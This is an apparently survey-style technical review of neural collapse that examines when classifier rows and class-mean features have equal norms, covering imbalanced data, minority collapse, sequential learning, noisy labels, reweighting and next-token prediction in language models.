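*LogitNorm*, a related method, divides the vector of class scores by its length during training. Its effect on detecting unfamiliar inputs depended strongly on the dataset. The next table shows the chance, in per cent, that a detector using the size of the scores ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. Guessing would give 50.

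| Training data | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 epochs | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 82.5 | 29.7 |

Fixing the size of the scores helped with ten classes but did serious harm with 200. The method normalises scores instead of features, so these results are only indirect evidence about feature norms.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests feature normalisation with a detector based on the curvature of the loss around each feature. On 200 ImageNet classes, full normalisation left the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs only 0.52 standard deviations apart and made their curvature nearly identical. Partial normalisation worked better than full normalisation or none. This suggests that a feature's raw length contains both useful information and noise, which would fit Müller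 and Hein's finding that variation in length can interfere with detection.

When the loss normalises the features, a detector can still use their raw length, measured before the division. But the loss no longer depends on that length, so training does little to keep it informative. Equal class norms, by contrast, make length easier to use as a signal. If the features of one familiar class were normally 30% shorter than the rest, a single cut-off on length would wrongly flag many of its ordinary members as unfamiliar.

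## When should norms stay unequal?

The proof that cross-entropy favours equal norms assumes that every class has the same number of training examples, but many datasets are imbalanced. Fang and colleagues point out that in Places2, a collection of scene photographs, the common classes have about eight times as many images as the rare ones. On such data, simplified models predict longer classifier rows for the common classes. They also predict longer mean features for the rare classes, unless weight decay is strong enough to reverse the order.

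### Why does class size matter?

A class has only one classifier row, but it has one feature vector for every example. Longer features for a common class therefore add more to the total squared length than longer features for a rare class. Suppose that the n features of a class coincide, and that the class needs its row length times its feature length to equal a. The total ‖w‖² + n‖h‖² is smallest when

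‖w‖² = a√n and ‖h‖² = a/√n

If one class has ten times as many examples as another and both need the same a, the larger class's row is 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.78 times as long as the smaller class's, and its features are 0.56 times as long. Training without penalties leads to the same split, because gradient flow keeps the squared norms of rows and features in balance.

This calculation treats each class separately, but margins depend on pairs of classes. In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis and colleagues solved the full problem for free features by minimising the total squared length with every margin at least 1. Half of the C classes are common and half are rare, and each common class has R times as many examples as a rare one. At the optimum, every margin is exactly 1, whatever R is. The correct class scores 1 − 1/C and the others −1/C, just as with balanced classes. Imbalance changes only the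 rows and features whose products give these scores. The researchers call this solution simplex-encoded-labels interpolation (SELI).

The lengths follow from the singular values of the matrix of scores. If each rare class has one example, the singular values are √R for directions that separate common classes from one another, 1 for directions that separate rare classes, and s = √((R + 1)/2) for the one direction that separates the two groups. The ratios of squared lengths, common to rare, are

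rows: [(1 − 2/C)√R + s/C] / [(1 − 2/C) + s/C]

mean features: [(1 − 2/C)/√R + 1/(Cs)] / [(1 − 2/C) + 1/(Cs)]

With ten classes and an imbalance of 10 to 1, s is 2.35. The ratio for rows is 2.76/1.03 = 2.67, so common classes have rows √2.67 = 1.63 times as long as rare classes do. The ratio for mean features is 0.296/0.843 = 0.35, so common classes have mean features √0.35 = 0.59 times as long. The next table gives the same ratios for other imbalances.

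| Imbalance R (ten classes) | Common row ÷ rare row | Common mean ÷ rare mean | Norm variation, rows | Norm variation, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

As R grows further, the ratio for rows levels off at about 3.5, while the ratio for mean features goes to zero. With many classes, the ratios approach the simple estimates of R^(1/4) for rows and R^(−1/4) for mean features.

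The predicted ratio also depends on the choice of centre. The table uses the average of the class means, which is zero in this geometry. Subtracting the average over all examples instead lowers the predicted ratio of mean features at 10 to 1 from 0.59 to 0.52.

### When do rare classes merge?

Fang and colleagues found a more drastic effect, which they call minority collapse. When they solved their layer-peeled model numerically for increasing imbalance, the angles between the rows of rare classes shrank steadily until, at a finite threshold, the rows became identical. Beyond this threshold, the model gives all rare classes the same probability for every input. They proved that the rows merge as the imbalance goes to infinity, but the finite threshold comes from their simulations.

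A model with ReLU features makes the threshold easy to derive. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, penalised rows and features as before but allowed no negative feature coordinates. They proved that at the optimum each class still collapses to its mean, the class means are perpendicular with lengths that depend on class size, and the rows sum to zero. In this arrangement, the objective splits into a separate problem for each class. For a class with n of the N examples and margin m, the part to minimise is

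(n/N) log(1 + (C − 1)e^(−m)) + m √(λ_W λ_H n(C − 1)/C)

The loss falls fastest at m = 0, at the rate (n/N)(C − 1)/C. If the penalty rises faster than that, no positive margin is worthwhile. This happens when

n ≤ N² λ_W λ_H C/(C − 1)

The features of a class below the threshold shrink to zero. Its classifier row stays nonzero because it still has to point away from the features of the common classes. All classes below the threshold end up with the same row.

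Above the threshold, the penalty still affects the ratios. At the optimum, the probability that an example leaves to wrong classes is proportional to 1/√n, which determines the margins. The squared length of the row of class c is then proportional to

(1 − 2/C) m_c √n_c + (1/C²) Σ m_k √n_k, where the sum runs over all classes k

The table gives the optimum for ten classes with a 10 to 1 imbalance. The strength of the penalty is expressed as the probability that the model assigns to wrong classes on rare examples. When this probability is 0.8, the margins are 0.81 for rare classes and 3.28 for common ones, so common rows are √7.33 = 2.71 times as long as rare ones.

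| Probability given to wrong classes, rare examples | Common row ÷ rare row | Common mean ÷ rare mean, centred |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 2.71 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 (collapsed) | 4.12 | 4.12 |

With a weak penalty, the ratios are close to those of SELI, so requiring nonnegative coordinates makes little difference. Rare classes have both shorter mean features and shorter rows when the penalty is strong.

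The penalty changes only the overall size of the solution when classes are balanced, but it also changes the shape when there are more than two classes and they are imbalanced. *Imbalance Trouble* proves that no positive penalty gives exactly the SELI geometry in that case, and that this geometry appears only in the limit as the penalty goes to zero. For any fixed imbalance, a weak enough penalty prevents minority collapse.

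Hong and Ling studied penalised cross-entropy with biases and without the ReLU restriction. They proved that features still collapse to their class means, and that classes of the same size are arranged symmetrically and share a bias. Norms can therefore be equal among classes of the same size but differ between classes of different sizes. They also derived the exact thresholds at which rare classes merge and at which all classes merge.

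Hong and Ling also conclude that the effect of imbalance fades, and NC2 and NC3 return, as all classes grow at a fixed ratio. But they analyse the matrix of scores, and symmetric scores don't guarantee equal norms. In SELI, the scores are symmetric at every imbalance, yet a fixed ratio of 10 to 1 keeps the norms unequal even in the limit. Dang and colleagues note that the earlier analysis doesn't determine the norms of the rows and features. So the result is weak evidence that norms become equal on large unbalanced datasets.

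### Does a common class pay more for long features?

The models differ in whether class size affects how much a class's features count. In the penalised model and in SELI, every example's feature counts towards the total, so lengthening the features of a common class adds more than lengthening those of a rare one. Fang and colleagues average the squared feature length within each class before applying their cap, so each class counts equally regardless of its size.

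When regularisation is weak, meaning that the caps in Fang and colleagues' model are loose, and the imbalance stays fixed, the optimum approaches an ordinary simplex with equal norms. Class size then affects only each class's weight in the loss, which shifts margins by a roughly constant amount that becomes negligible as margins grow. With tighter caps, common classes get longer classifier rows and longer features. The model with a penalty for every example predicts longer features for rare classes in the same situation, as long as the penalty is weak.

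Real weight decay acts on weights shared by all images, so neither assumption is obviously right. Both are compatible with longer rows for common classes, so it is more informative to measure whether common or rare classes have longer mean features.

### How well do trained networks match?

Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five common and five rare classes. Each common class had 1, 5, 10 or 100 times as many images as each rare class, and every training set had 25,250 images. They used SGD with a weight decay of 0.0005 for 350 epochs, and most networks reached zero training error around epoch 120.

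For every pair of a common and a rare class, the researchers divided one row length by the other and computed the ratio's relative deviation from the SELI formula. They report that the measured row ratios agree with the predicted values, whereas equal norms fit badly. The match for mean features was less convincing, particularly at 100 to 1. These results appear only as graphs, so there are no tabulated ratios to compare with 1.42, 1.63 and 2.40. The evidence that common classes have longer rows is therefore good, but the evidence on features is too weak to decide between the two assumptions about cost.

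Slow convergence may explain part of the mismatch. In a simulation of the free-feature model with four classes, SGD without weight decay was still approaching SELI after 100,000 epochs, and it did so more slowly at higher imbalance. As with balanced classes, gradient descent is guaranteed only to approach a critical point of the margin problem. Weight decay in the real networks could also have shifted the ratios. But on CIFAR-10 with 10-to-1 imbalance, the rows of the ResNet were closer to the SELI prediction than to any of the penalised predictions tested.

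Fang and colleagues looked for minority collapse in VGG and ResNet networks on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The angles between rare-class rows shrank to zero at high imbalance. With seven common classes, this took an imbalance ratio of 3,000 on FashionMNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10 for ResNet18. Stronger weight decay lowers the threshold. For VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the rows merged at a ratio of roughly 100 with a weight decay of 0.005, but only above 1,000 with 0.0005.

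They also measured the norm variation among the rare-class rows when those classes had no training examples, and it was at most 0.00014 in all twelve combinations of network, dataset and number of common classes. The norms are nearly equal because the row of a class without examples only moves away from the features of other classes, and weight decay removes what remains of its random starting point, so all such rows end up in the same place. Low norm variation within a group of classes can therefore be a symptom of minority collapse rather than a result of balanced training, so it needs checking against the angles between the rows.

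### Do long rows cause the errors on rare classes?

Test error is high on rare classes even when the network fits every training image. In *Imbalance Trouble*, the average test error of ResNets on the five rare classes of CIFAR-10 was 13.8% when the classes were balanced, 58.8% at an imbalance of 10 to 1, and 98.1% at 100 to 1. Part of the increase comes from having fewer training images, since the number per rare class fell from 2,525 to about 460 and then to 50.

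In the SELI geometry, the decision boundary between two classes crosses the line between their means at the midpoint, even when their rows differ in length, because the difference between the two scores is 1 at one mean and −1 at the other. Along that line, this contradicts a common explanation, repeated by Dang and colleagues, that the longer rows of common classes push the boundary towards the rare ones.

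Penalties shift the boundary because they leave common classes with wider margins. In the ReLU model with a 10 to 1 imbalance, when the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to wrong classes on rare examples, those examples have a margin of 4.4 and common examples have a margin of 5.6. The boundary then lies 44% of the way from the rare mean to the common one. If that probability is 0.5, the boundary lies 36% of the way. Unequal margins are therefore a more direct cause of bias than unequal rows. Errors on rare classes may also arise because their test features land far from the mean of the few training examples.

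### Classes learned one after another

A network that learns its classes in sequence can train on very unequal class sizes even if the full dataset is balanced. Many of these networks use replay, which mixes a small store of old examples into the new training data. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) studied sequential learning in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, using ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-100 and two other image datasets.

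When each task adds new classes to a single classifier, old classes behave like rare ones. Without replay, the loss no longer includes examples from the old classes, and they undergo minority collapse: their features move towards zero and their classifier rows become the same. This matches the ReLU model under a strong penalty, where rare classes have shorter features.

Lanzillotta and colleagues report that a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with 5% replay preserved the simplex across tasks when each batch represented old and new classes equally. If a stored class has a twentieth as many distinct images as a new one, a model that penalizes every example's features would still predict classifier rows about 20^(1/4) = 2.1 times as long for the new classes. A preserved simplex fits Fang and colleagues' assumption better, though Lanzillotta and colleagues present this result in graphs and not as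 separate norm values.

Even then, equality holds only for the examples used in training. Old images outside the store behave like images from classes the network has never seen. Lanzillotta and colleagues derive that, late in training, the mean feature of such a class shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, the mean falls to 61% of its original length after 100,000 steps. The mean feature of a class's stored examples can therefore have a normal length while the mean of the whole class is much shorter.

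Norms also become unequal across tasks when each task has its own classifier. The softmax then compares only classes from the same task, so the loss doesn't tie the scale of one task's vectors to that of another. Lanzillotta and colleagues found neural collapse within every task, but the lengths of class means varied between tasks. Minority collapse didn't occur, even without replay.

### Noisy labels and similar classes

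Wrong labels can create an imbalance in a balanced dataset. Suppose each of ten classes has 5,000 images, but 1,000 cats are labeled "dog". A network that fits all the labels then treats 4,000 images as cats and 6,000 as dogs, so the simple estimate makes the dog row about 11% longer than the cat row. Networks collapse even when they fit wrong labels, as Zhu and colleagues showed with random labels. The measured norms also depend on whether the researcher computes class means from the given labels or the true ones. If the training features form a perfect simplex by given label, the mean of all true cats is about 20% shorter than a normal class mean, because a fifth of their features are in the dog cluster.

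Norms also stay unequal when the network can't fully separate two classes. If identical images carry one label 90% of the time and another 10%, the loss is lowest when the margin between those two classes is log 9, or 2.2. Margins over all other classes can keep growing, so the two classes move closer together relative to the rest. In the extreme case, the ten class means lie on nine perpendicular vectors of equal length, with two classes sharing one vector. After centring, the means of those two classes are 12% shorter than the others, because having two classes at the same point shifts the global mean towards it.

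These calculations are for idealised features. The evidence on class difficulty from real networks is less direct, and is mainly that hard examples have shorter features.

### Can reweighting restore equal norms?

Oversampling repeats the examples of rare classes during training. Fang and colleagues proved that, in the layer-peeled model, repeating each rare example R times has the same effect as giving the rare class R times as many examples. Oversampling until all classes are the same size therefore restores the balanced solution, including its equal norms.

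The experiments on real networks measured how oversampling affected angles and accuracy, but not norms. At a class imbalance of 1,000 to 1, more oversampling widened the angles between rare-class rows. On FashionMNIST, the best oversampling rate raised rare-class test accuracy by 13.5 to 36.9 percentage points for VGG11 and by 2.6 to 19.2 points for ResNet18. The best rate for test accuracy was never the full 1,000, which is the rate that restores symmetry in the model.

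Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare examples by a constant. Logit adjustment adds a constant to each class's score during training, based on how common the class is. Both mainly shift the margins by a fixed amount. Without weight decay, the margins grow without limit and the shift becomes negligible, so neither method changes the final SELI ratios.

Multiplying the scores by class-dependent factors changes the limit because it changes the ratios between margins. Behnia and colleagues (2023) extended the SELI analysis to several such variants of cross-entropy. But if every example's feature is penalized, no choice of margins can make both the rows and the features equal in length across classes. The penalty is smallest when a row is longer than its features by a factor proportional to √n, where n is the number of examples in the class. If common classes have 10 times as many examples as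 rare ones, equal rows would leave common classes with features only about 0.32 times as long as those of rare classes.

An explicit penalty on the scores also equalises the margins without equalising the norms. Thrampoulidis and colleagues added one to the free-feature model with four classes, along with a penalty on rows and features that they gradually reduced. All margins converged to the same value at imbalances of both 10 to 1 and 100 to 1, but the rows and features approached SELI. For four classes at 10 to 1, SELI has rows 1.41 times as long for common classes as for rare ones, and features 0.66 times as long.

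Other methods impose equal norms from the start. Yang and colleagues (2022), as described by Dang and colleagues, fix the classifier as a simplex and train only the features, which then converge to a simplex in the same directions however imbalanced the classes are. But equal norms don't guarantee better accuracy, as Koromilas and colleagues showed when they tested a fixed simplex on long-tailed CIFAR-100.

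## Do language models and other many-class models equalise their norms?

Class norms in language models seem to vary less as the models get larger and train for longer, but the available measurements don't show them becoming equal. Language modelling also violates the assumptions used to prove that cross-entropy favours equal norms.

### Why is predicting the next token different?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and predicts each token from the ones before it, so every token in the vocabulary is a class. The feature h is the model's final vector at one position in the text, and a token's class mean is the average feature over all positions where that token comes next. The classifier rows are usually called output embeddings or unembedding vectors.

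In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan describe four differences from the usual setting:

- There are far more classes than feature coordinates. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000.
- Class sizes are very unequal. In TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, a token has 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.
- The same context can precede different tokens. Over half of the TinyStories sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and only three-quarters of these continue with a comma.
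- Training usually lasts only a few epochs and stops far from zero error.

The third difference rules out full collapse. A model computes the same feature for identical contexts, so the feature for "Once upon a time" belongs to the comma's class and to other classes. The best prediction gives the comma a probability of 75%, so the average loss on these examples cannot fall below 0.56, however long training continues.

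### What replaces the simplex?

A simplex ETF of C vectors needs at least C − 1 dimensions, so it can't exist in d dimensions when there are more than d + 1 classes. Equal norms are still possible, since any number of vectors can end on the same sphere centred at the origin.

The angles do face a limit. For C directions in d dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between different directions is at least

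√((C − d) / (d(C − 1)))

With 29,233 classes, this is 0.125 in 64 dimensions and 0.031 in 1,024. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes the same pattern, with squared cosines shrinking in proportion to 1/d, and reports that four families of open language models match its predictions. The extra dimensions alone can therefore make angles more even in wider models.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, replace the simplex with a "softmax code", an arrangement of points on a sphere that keeps each point as far as possible from the region enclosed by the others. In two dimensions the points are evenly spaced around a circle, and with at most d + 1 classes in d dimensions they form a simplex ETF. Jiang and colleagues prove that the classifier rows form a softmax code at the optimum if all rows and features have length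 1 and the temperature goes to zero. In that limit, the smallest margin dominates the loss.

This theorem assumes equal norms before centring. For five classes in three dimensions, one softmax code uses the directions ±x, ±y and +z. Subtracting their nonzero average leaves four vectors of length 1.02 and one of length 0.8, a norm variation of 0.09. Another softmax code, with three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and two perpendicular to it, still has equal norms after centring.

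Jiang and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 with two-dimensional features on 30 classes of CIFAR-100, using weight decay instead of fixed lengths. The class means had different lengths, and although each classifier row pointed the same way as its class mean, the ratio of their lengths varied between classes. The same happened in the unconstrained features model with one example per class, so neither shared weights nor class imbalance can explain it. The proof of equal norms does not apply here, because it relies on a lower bound that only a simplex can reach.

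The experiment shows that cross-entropy with balanced classes doesn't always favour equal norms, but the effect may be weaker in language models, whose feature spaces are much less cramped than two dimensions. With thirty evenly spaced directions in a plane, neighbouring directions are 12 degrees apart, whereas even the closest pair among 29,233 random directions in 1,024 dimensions is nearly 80 degrees apart.

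### How do norms change with scale?

Wu and Papyan trained small models based on GPT-Neo, an open transformer, on 2.1 million stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories gave about 470 million training examples and 29,233 token classes. The models had 64 to 1,024 feature coordinates and 1 to 12 layers. Each was trained for 1, 3 or 10 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005 or 0.1.

The researchers computed the class means by passing the training text through each trained model. The global mean was the unweighted average of the class means, so rare and common tokens counted equally.

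The average logarithm of the centred norms grew with width and training, and slightly with depth. The variation of these logarithms fell as models became wider or deeper, but levelled off in sufficiently deep and well-trained models. *Linguistic Collapse* shows these results in graphs, without a table of values.

Models whose norms varied less also tended to have a lower validation loss, but this link disappeared among models of the same size. Among 21 two-layer models that differed only in the order of their training data, variation in the norms accounted for less than 3% of the differences in loss (p = 0.49). Norms may therefore become more equal with scale without improving predictions, although this test covered only one small architecture trained for one epoch.

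### What does taking logarithms hide?

Wu and Papyan measure equality by the logarithmic norm variation:

std(log r_1, …, log r_C) / avg(log r_1, …, log r_C)

The numerator depends only on ratios between norms, as it should, but the denominator depends on their overall size. In the next table, half the classes have one norm and the other half have twice that norm.

| The two norms | Norm variation | Logarithmic norm variation |
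|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 and 10 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 50 and 100 | 0.33 | 0.081 |
| 500 and 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.053 |

The logarithmic measure falls as the norms grow, even if the long norms remain twice as long as the short ones. The average log norm grew with scale, so some of the reported fall would have happened without any change in the ratios.

This matters most for comparisons between widths. Before any trained gains are applied, layer normalisation gives features a norm of 8 at width 64 and 32 at width 1,024. If typical class norms grew from 8 to 32 with their ratios unchanged, the logarithmic measure would still fall by 40%. The norm variation of random vectors also falls with width, from about 0.09 at 64 to 0.02 at 1,024. The fall with depth is better evidence of more equal norms, because the width stays fixed and the average norm grows only slightly.

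Taking logarithms makes the differences between norms look much smaller. For the model with 12 layers, width 1,024 and 10 epochs of training, *Linguistic Collapse* lists scaled norms for 15 words with several meanings, such as "bank" and "spring". They range from 43.5 for "wave" to 114.7 for "match", compared with an average of 106.9 over all tokens. Among these 15 words, the norm variation is 0.26, but the logarithmic norm variation is only 0.063. The researchers picked the words for their multiple meanings, so 0.26 isn't an estimate for the whole vocabulary. Still, large differences remained in one of the largest and longest-trained models.

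### Do common tokens have shorter vectors?

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured class means in 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In every model, more frequent tokens tended to have shorter centred means, with rank correlations between −0.25 and −0.38. Theoretical models of imbalanced classes predict a relationship in the same direction when weight decay is weak. But a rank correlation doesn't show how large the differences are, and the means come from the layer before the last, so they don't quite describe the features that the classifier receives.

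Part of the correlation may arise because Abrahao's global mean weights tokens by frequency, which places it closer to the means of common tokens. If all uncentred means were perpendicular and equally long, the mean of a token that made up 5% of the text would be about 5% closer to the global mean than that of a rare token.

Rare tokens also have longer means because fewer contexts go into the average. In 13 of the 14 models, differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79% to 91% of the total variance. If the share is 85% for every token and the contexts are independent, a token with 50 examples, Abrahao's minimum, has a mean about 6% longer than that of a very common token. With a single example, the mean would be 2.6 times as long. This effect could matter more in *Linguistic Collapse*, which includes every token that appears in the stories.

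Even among common tokens, a wider spread of features shortens the mean, as it does for image classes under layer normalisation. If two tokens' features have the same average squared distance from the global mean, but variation between contexts accounts for 80% of it for one token and 90% for the other, the first token's centred mean is about 1.4 times as long. Words with several meanings appear in more varied contexts, which may be why 13 of the 15 such words listed by Wu and Papyan have shorter means than the average token.

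The evidence on output embeddings is mixed. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, plotted norms against token frequency in OLMo-1B, an open language model, after 20 billion tokens of training. The norms rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell for the most common tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds that tokens GPT-2 is less likely to generate tend to have larger output embedding norms. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier studies in which frequent tokens had smaller embedding norms than rare ones.

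*Lost in Interpolation* (2026) provides a counterexample: a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several steps, whose token embeddings have nearly the same length across four orders of magnitude in frequency rank. Training may not have equalised these lengths, since random vectors already have similar lengths. In the version of OLMo-1B with separate input and output embeddings, the input norms also stayed between about 0.8 and 1.0, and Lopardo and colleagues found that these embeddings had barely moved from their starting values.

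Abrahao also grouped tokens into categories and averaged the output embeddings in each. Categories with more distinct tokens had shorter averages in all 24 comparisons. The proposed explanation is weight decay, which penalises every token's row, so a component shared by all rows in a category incurs a larger total penalty in a large category. But averaging more vectors that point in different directions also gives a shorter result, so the pattern is weak evidence about the norms of individual tokens.

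### How does the final normalisation affect row norms?

Most language models normalise the final vector just before the classifier. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes that Pythia uses layer normalisation, while Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which rescales the vector without first subtracting its mean. Both methods then multiply each coordinate by a trained gain.

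These gains change how much each entry of a row contributes to the scores. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length, but with gains of 1 and 3 they act like rows of length 1 and 3. The stored rows can therefore have equal norms when the effective norms differ, or the reverse. For this reason, the study of singular directions multiplies the gains into the rows before analysing them. It also subtracts the average row.

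Layer normalisation can also add a trained shift β, which adds w_c · β to the score of token c in every context and so acts as a bias for each token. Many language models have no separate biases, so a row w_c may be long partly because it has to encode how common its token is.

### Are the norms heading towards equality?

The average cosine is a way to check for equal norms without using logarithms. Abrahao points out that if centred vectors sum to zero and have equal norms, their average cosine is exactly −1/(C − 1), however they are arranged. For the 29,233 tokens in TinyStories, that is −0.00003. The average in the 12-layer model that provided the word norms was +0.0005, so its class norms can't all have been equal.

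This also gives a minimum for the norm variation. With an average cosine of 0.0005, the unit vectors along the centred class means average to a vector of length 0.023. The centred means themselves sum to zero, so their lengths must differ enough to cancel this average, which requires a norm variation of at least 0.023. The true value could be much higher.

This and the levelling-off in deep, well-trained models suggest that norms become more similar as models grow, but not equal. More training might not make them equal either. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) studies a simplified model in which several tokens can follow the same context. As the penalty on the vectors goes to zero, their norms grow without limit, and the growing part of the scores approaches a direction that depends only on which tokens can follow which contexts. In real text these patterns differ from token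 to token, so no symmetry would make the norms equal.

Transformers can come much closer to collapse when the task is simpler. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages in which each context has only one correct next token. One language had 800 examples and eight labels, and the largest model had 64 feature coordinates, more than enough for a simplex. After 30 epochs, labels that shared a colour or shape had similar features. By epoch 10,000, the features had moved towards a simplex ETF. This suggests that the obstacle to collapse in ordinary language models is the task, not the transformer design. The main measure combines norms and angles, however, so it doesn't show how equal the norms became.

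A more direct test would track the ordinary norm variation throughout the training of one large model, comparing tokens of similar frequency. Pythia would be suitable because its developers released 154 checkpoints for each model size.
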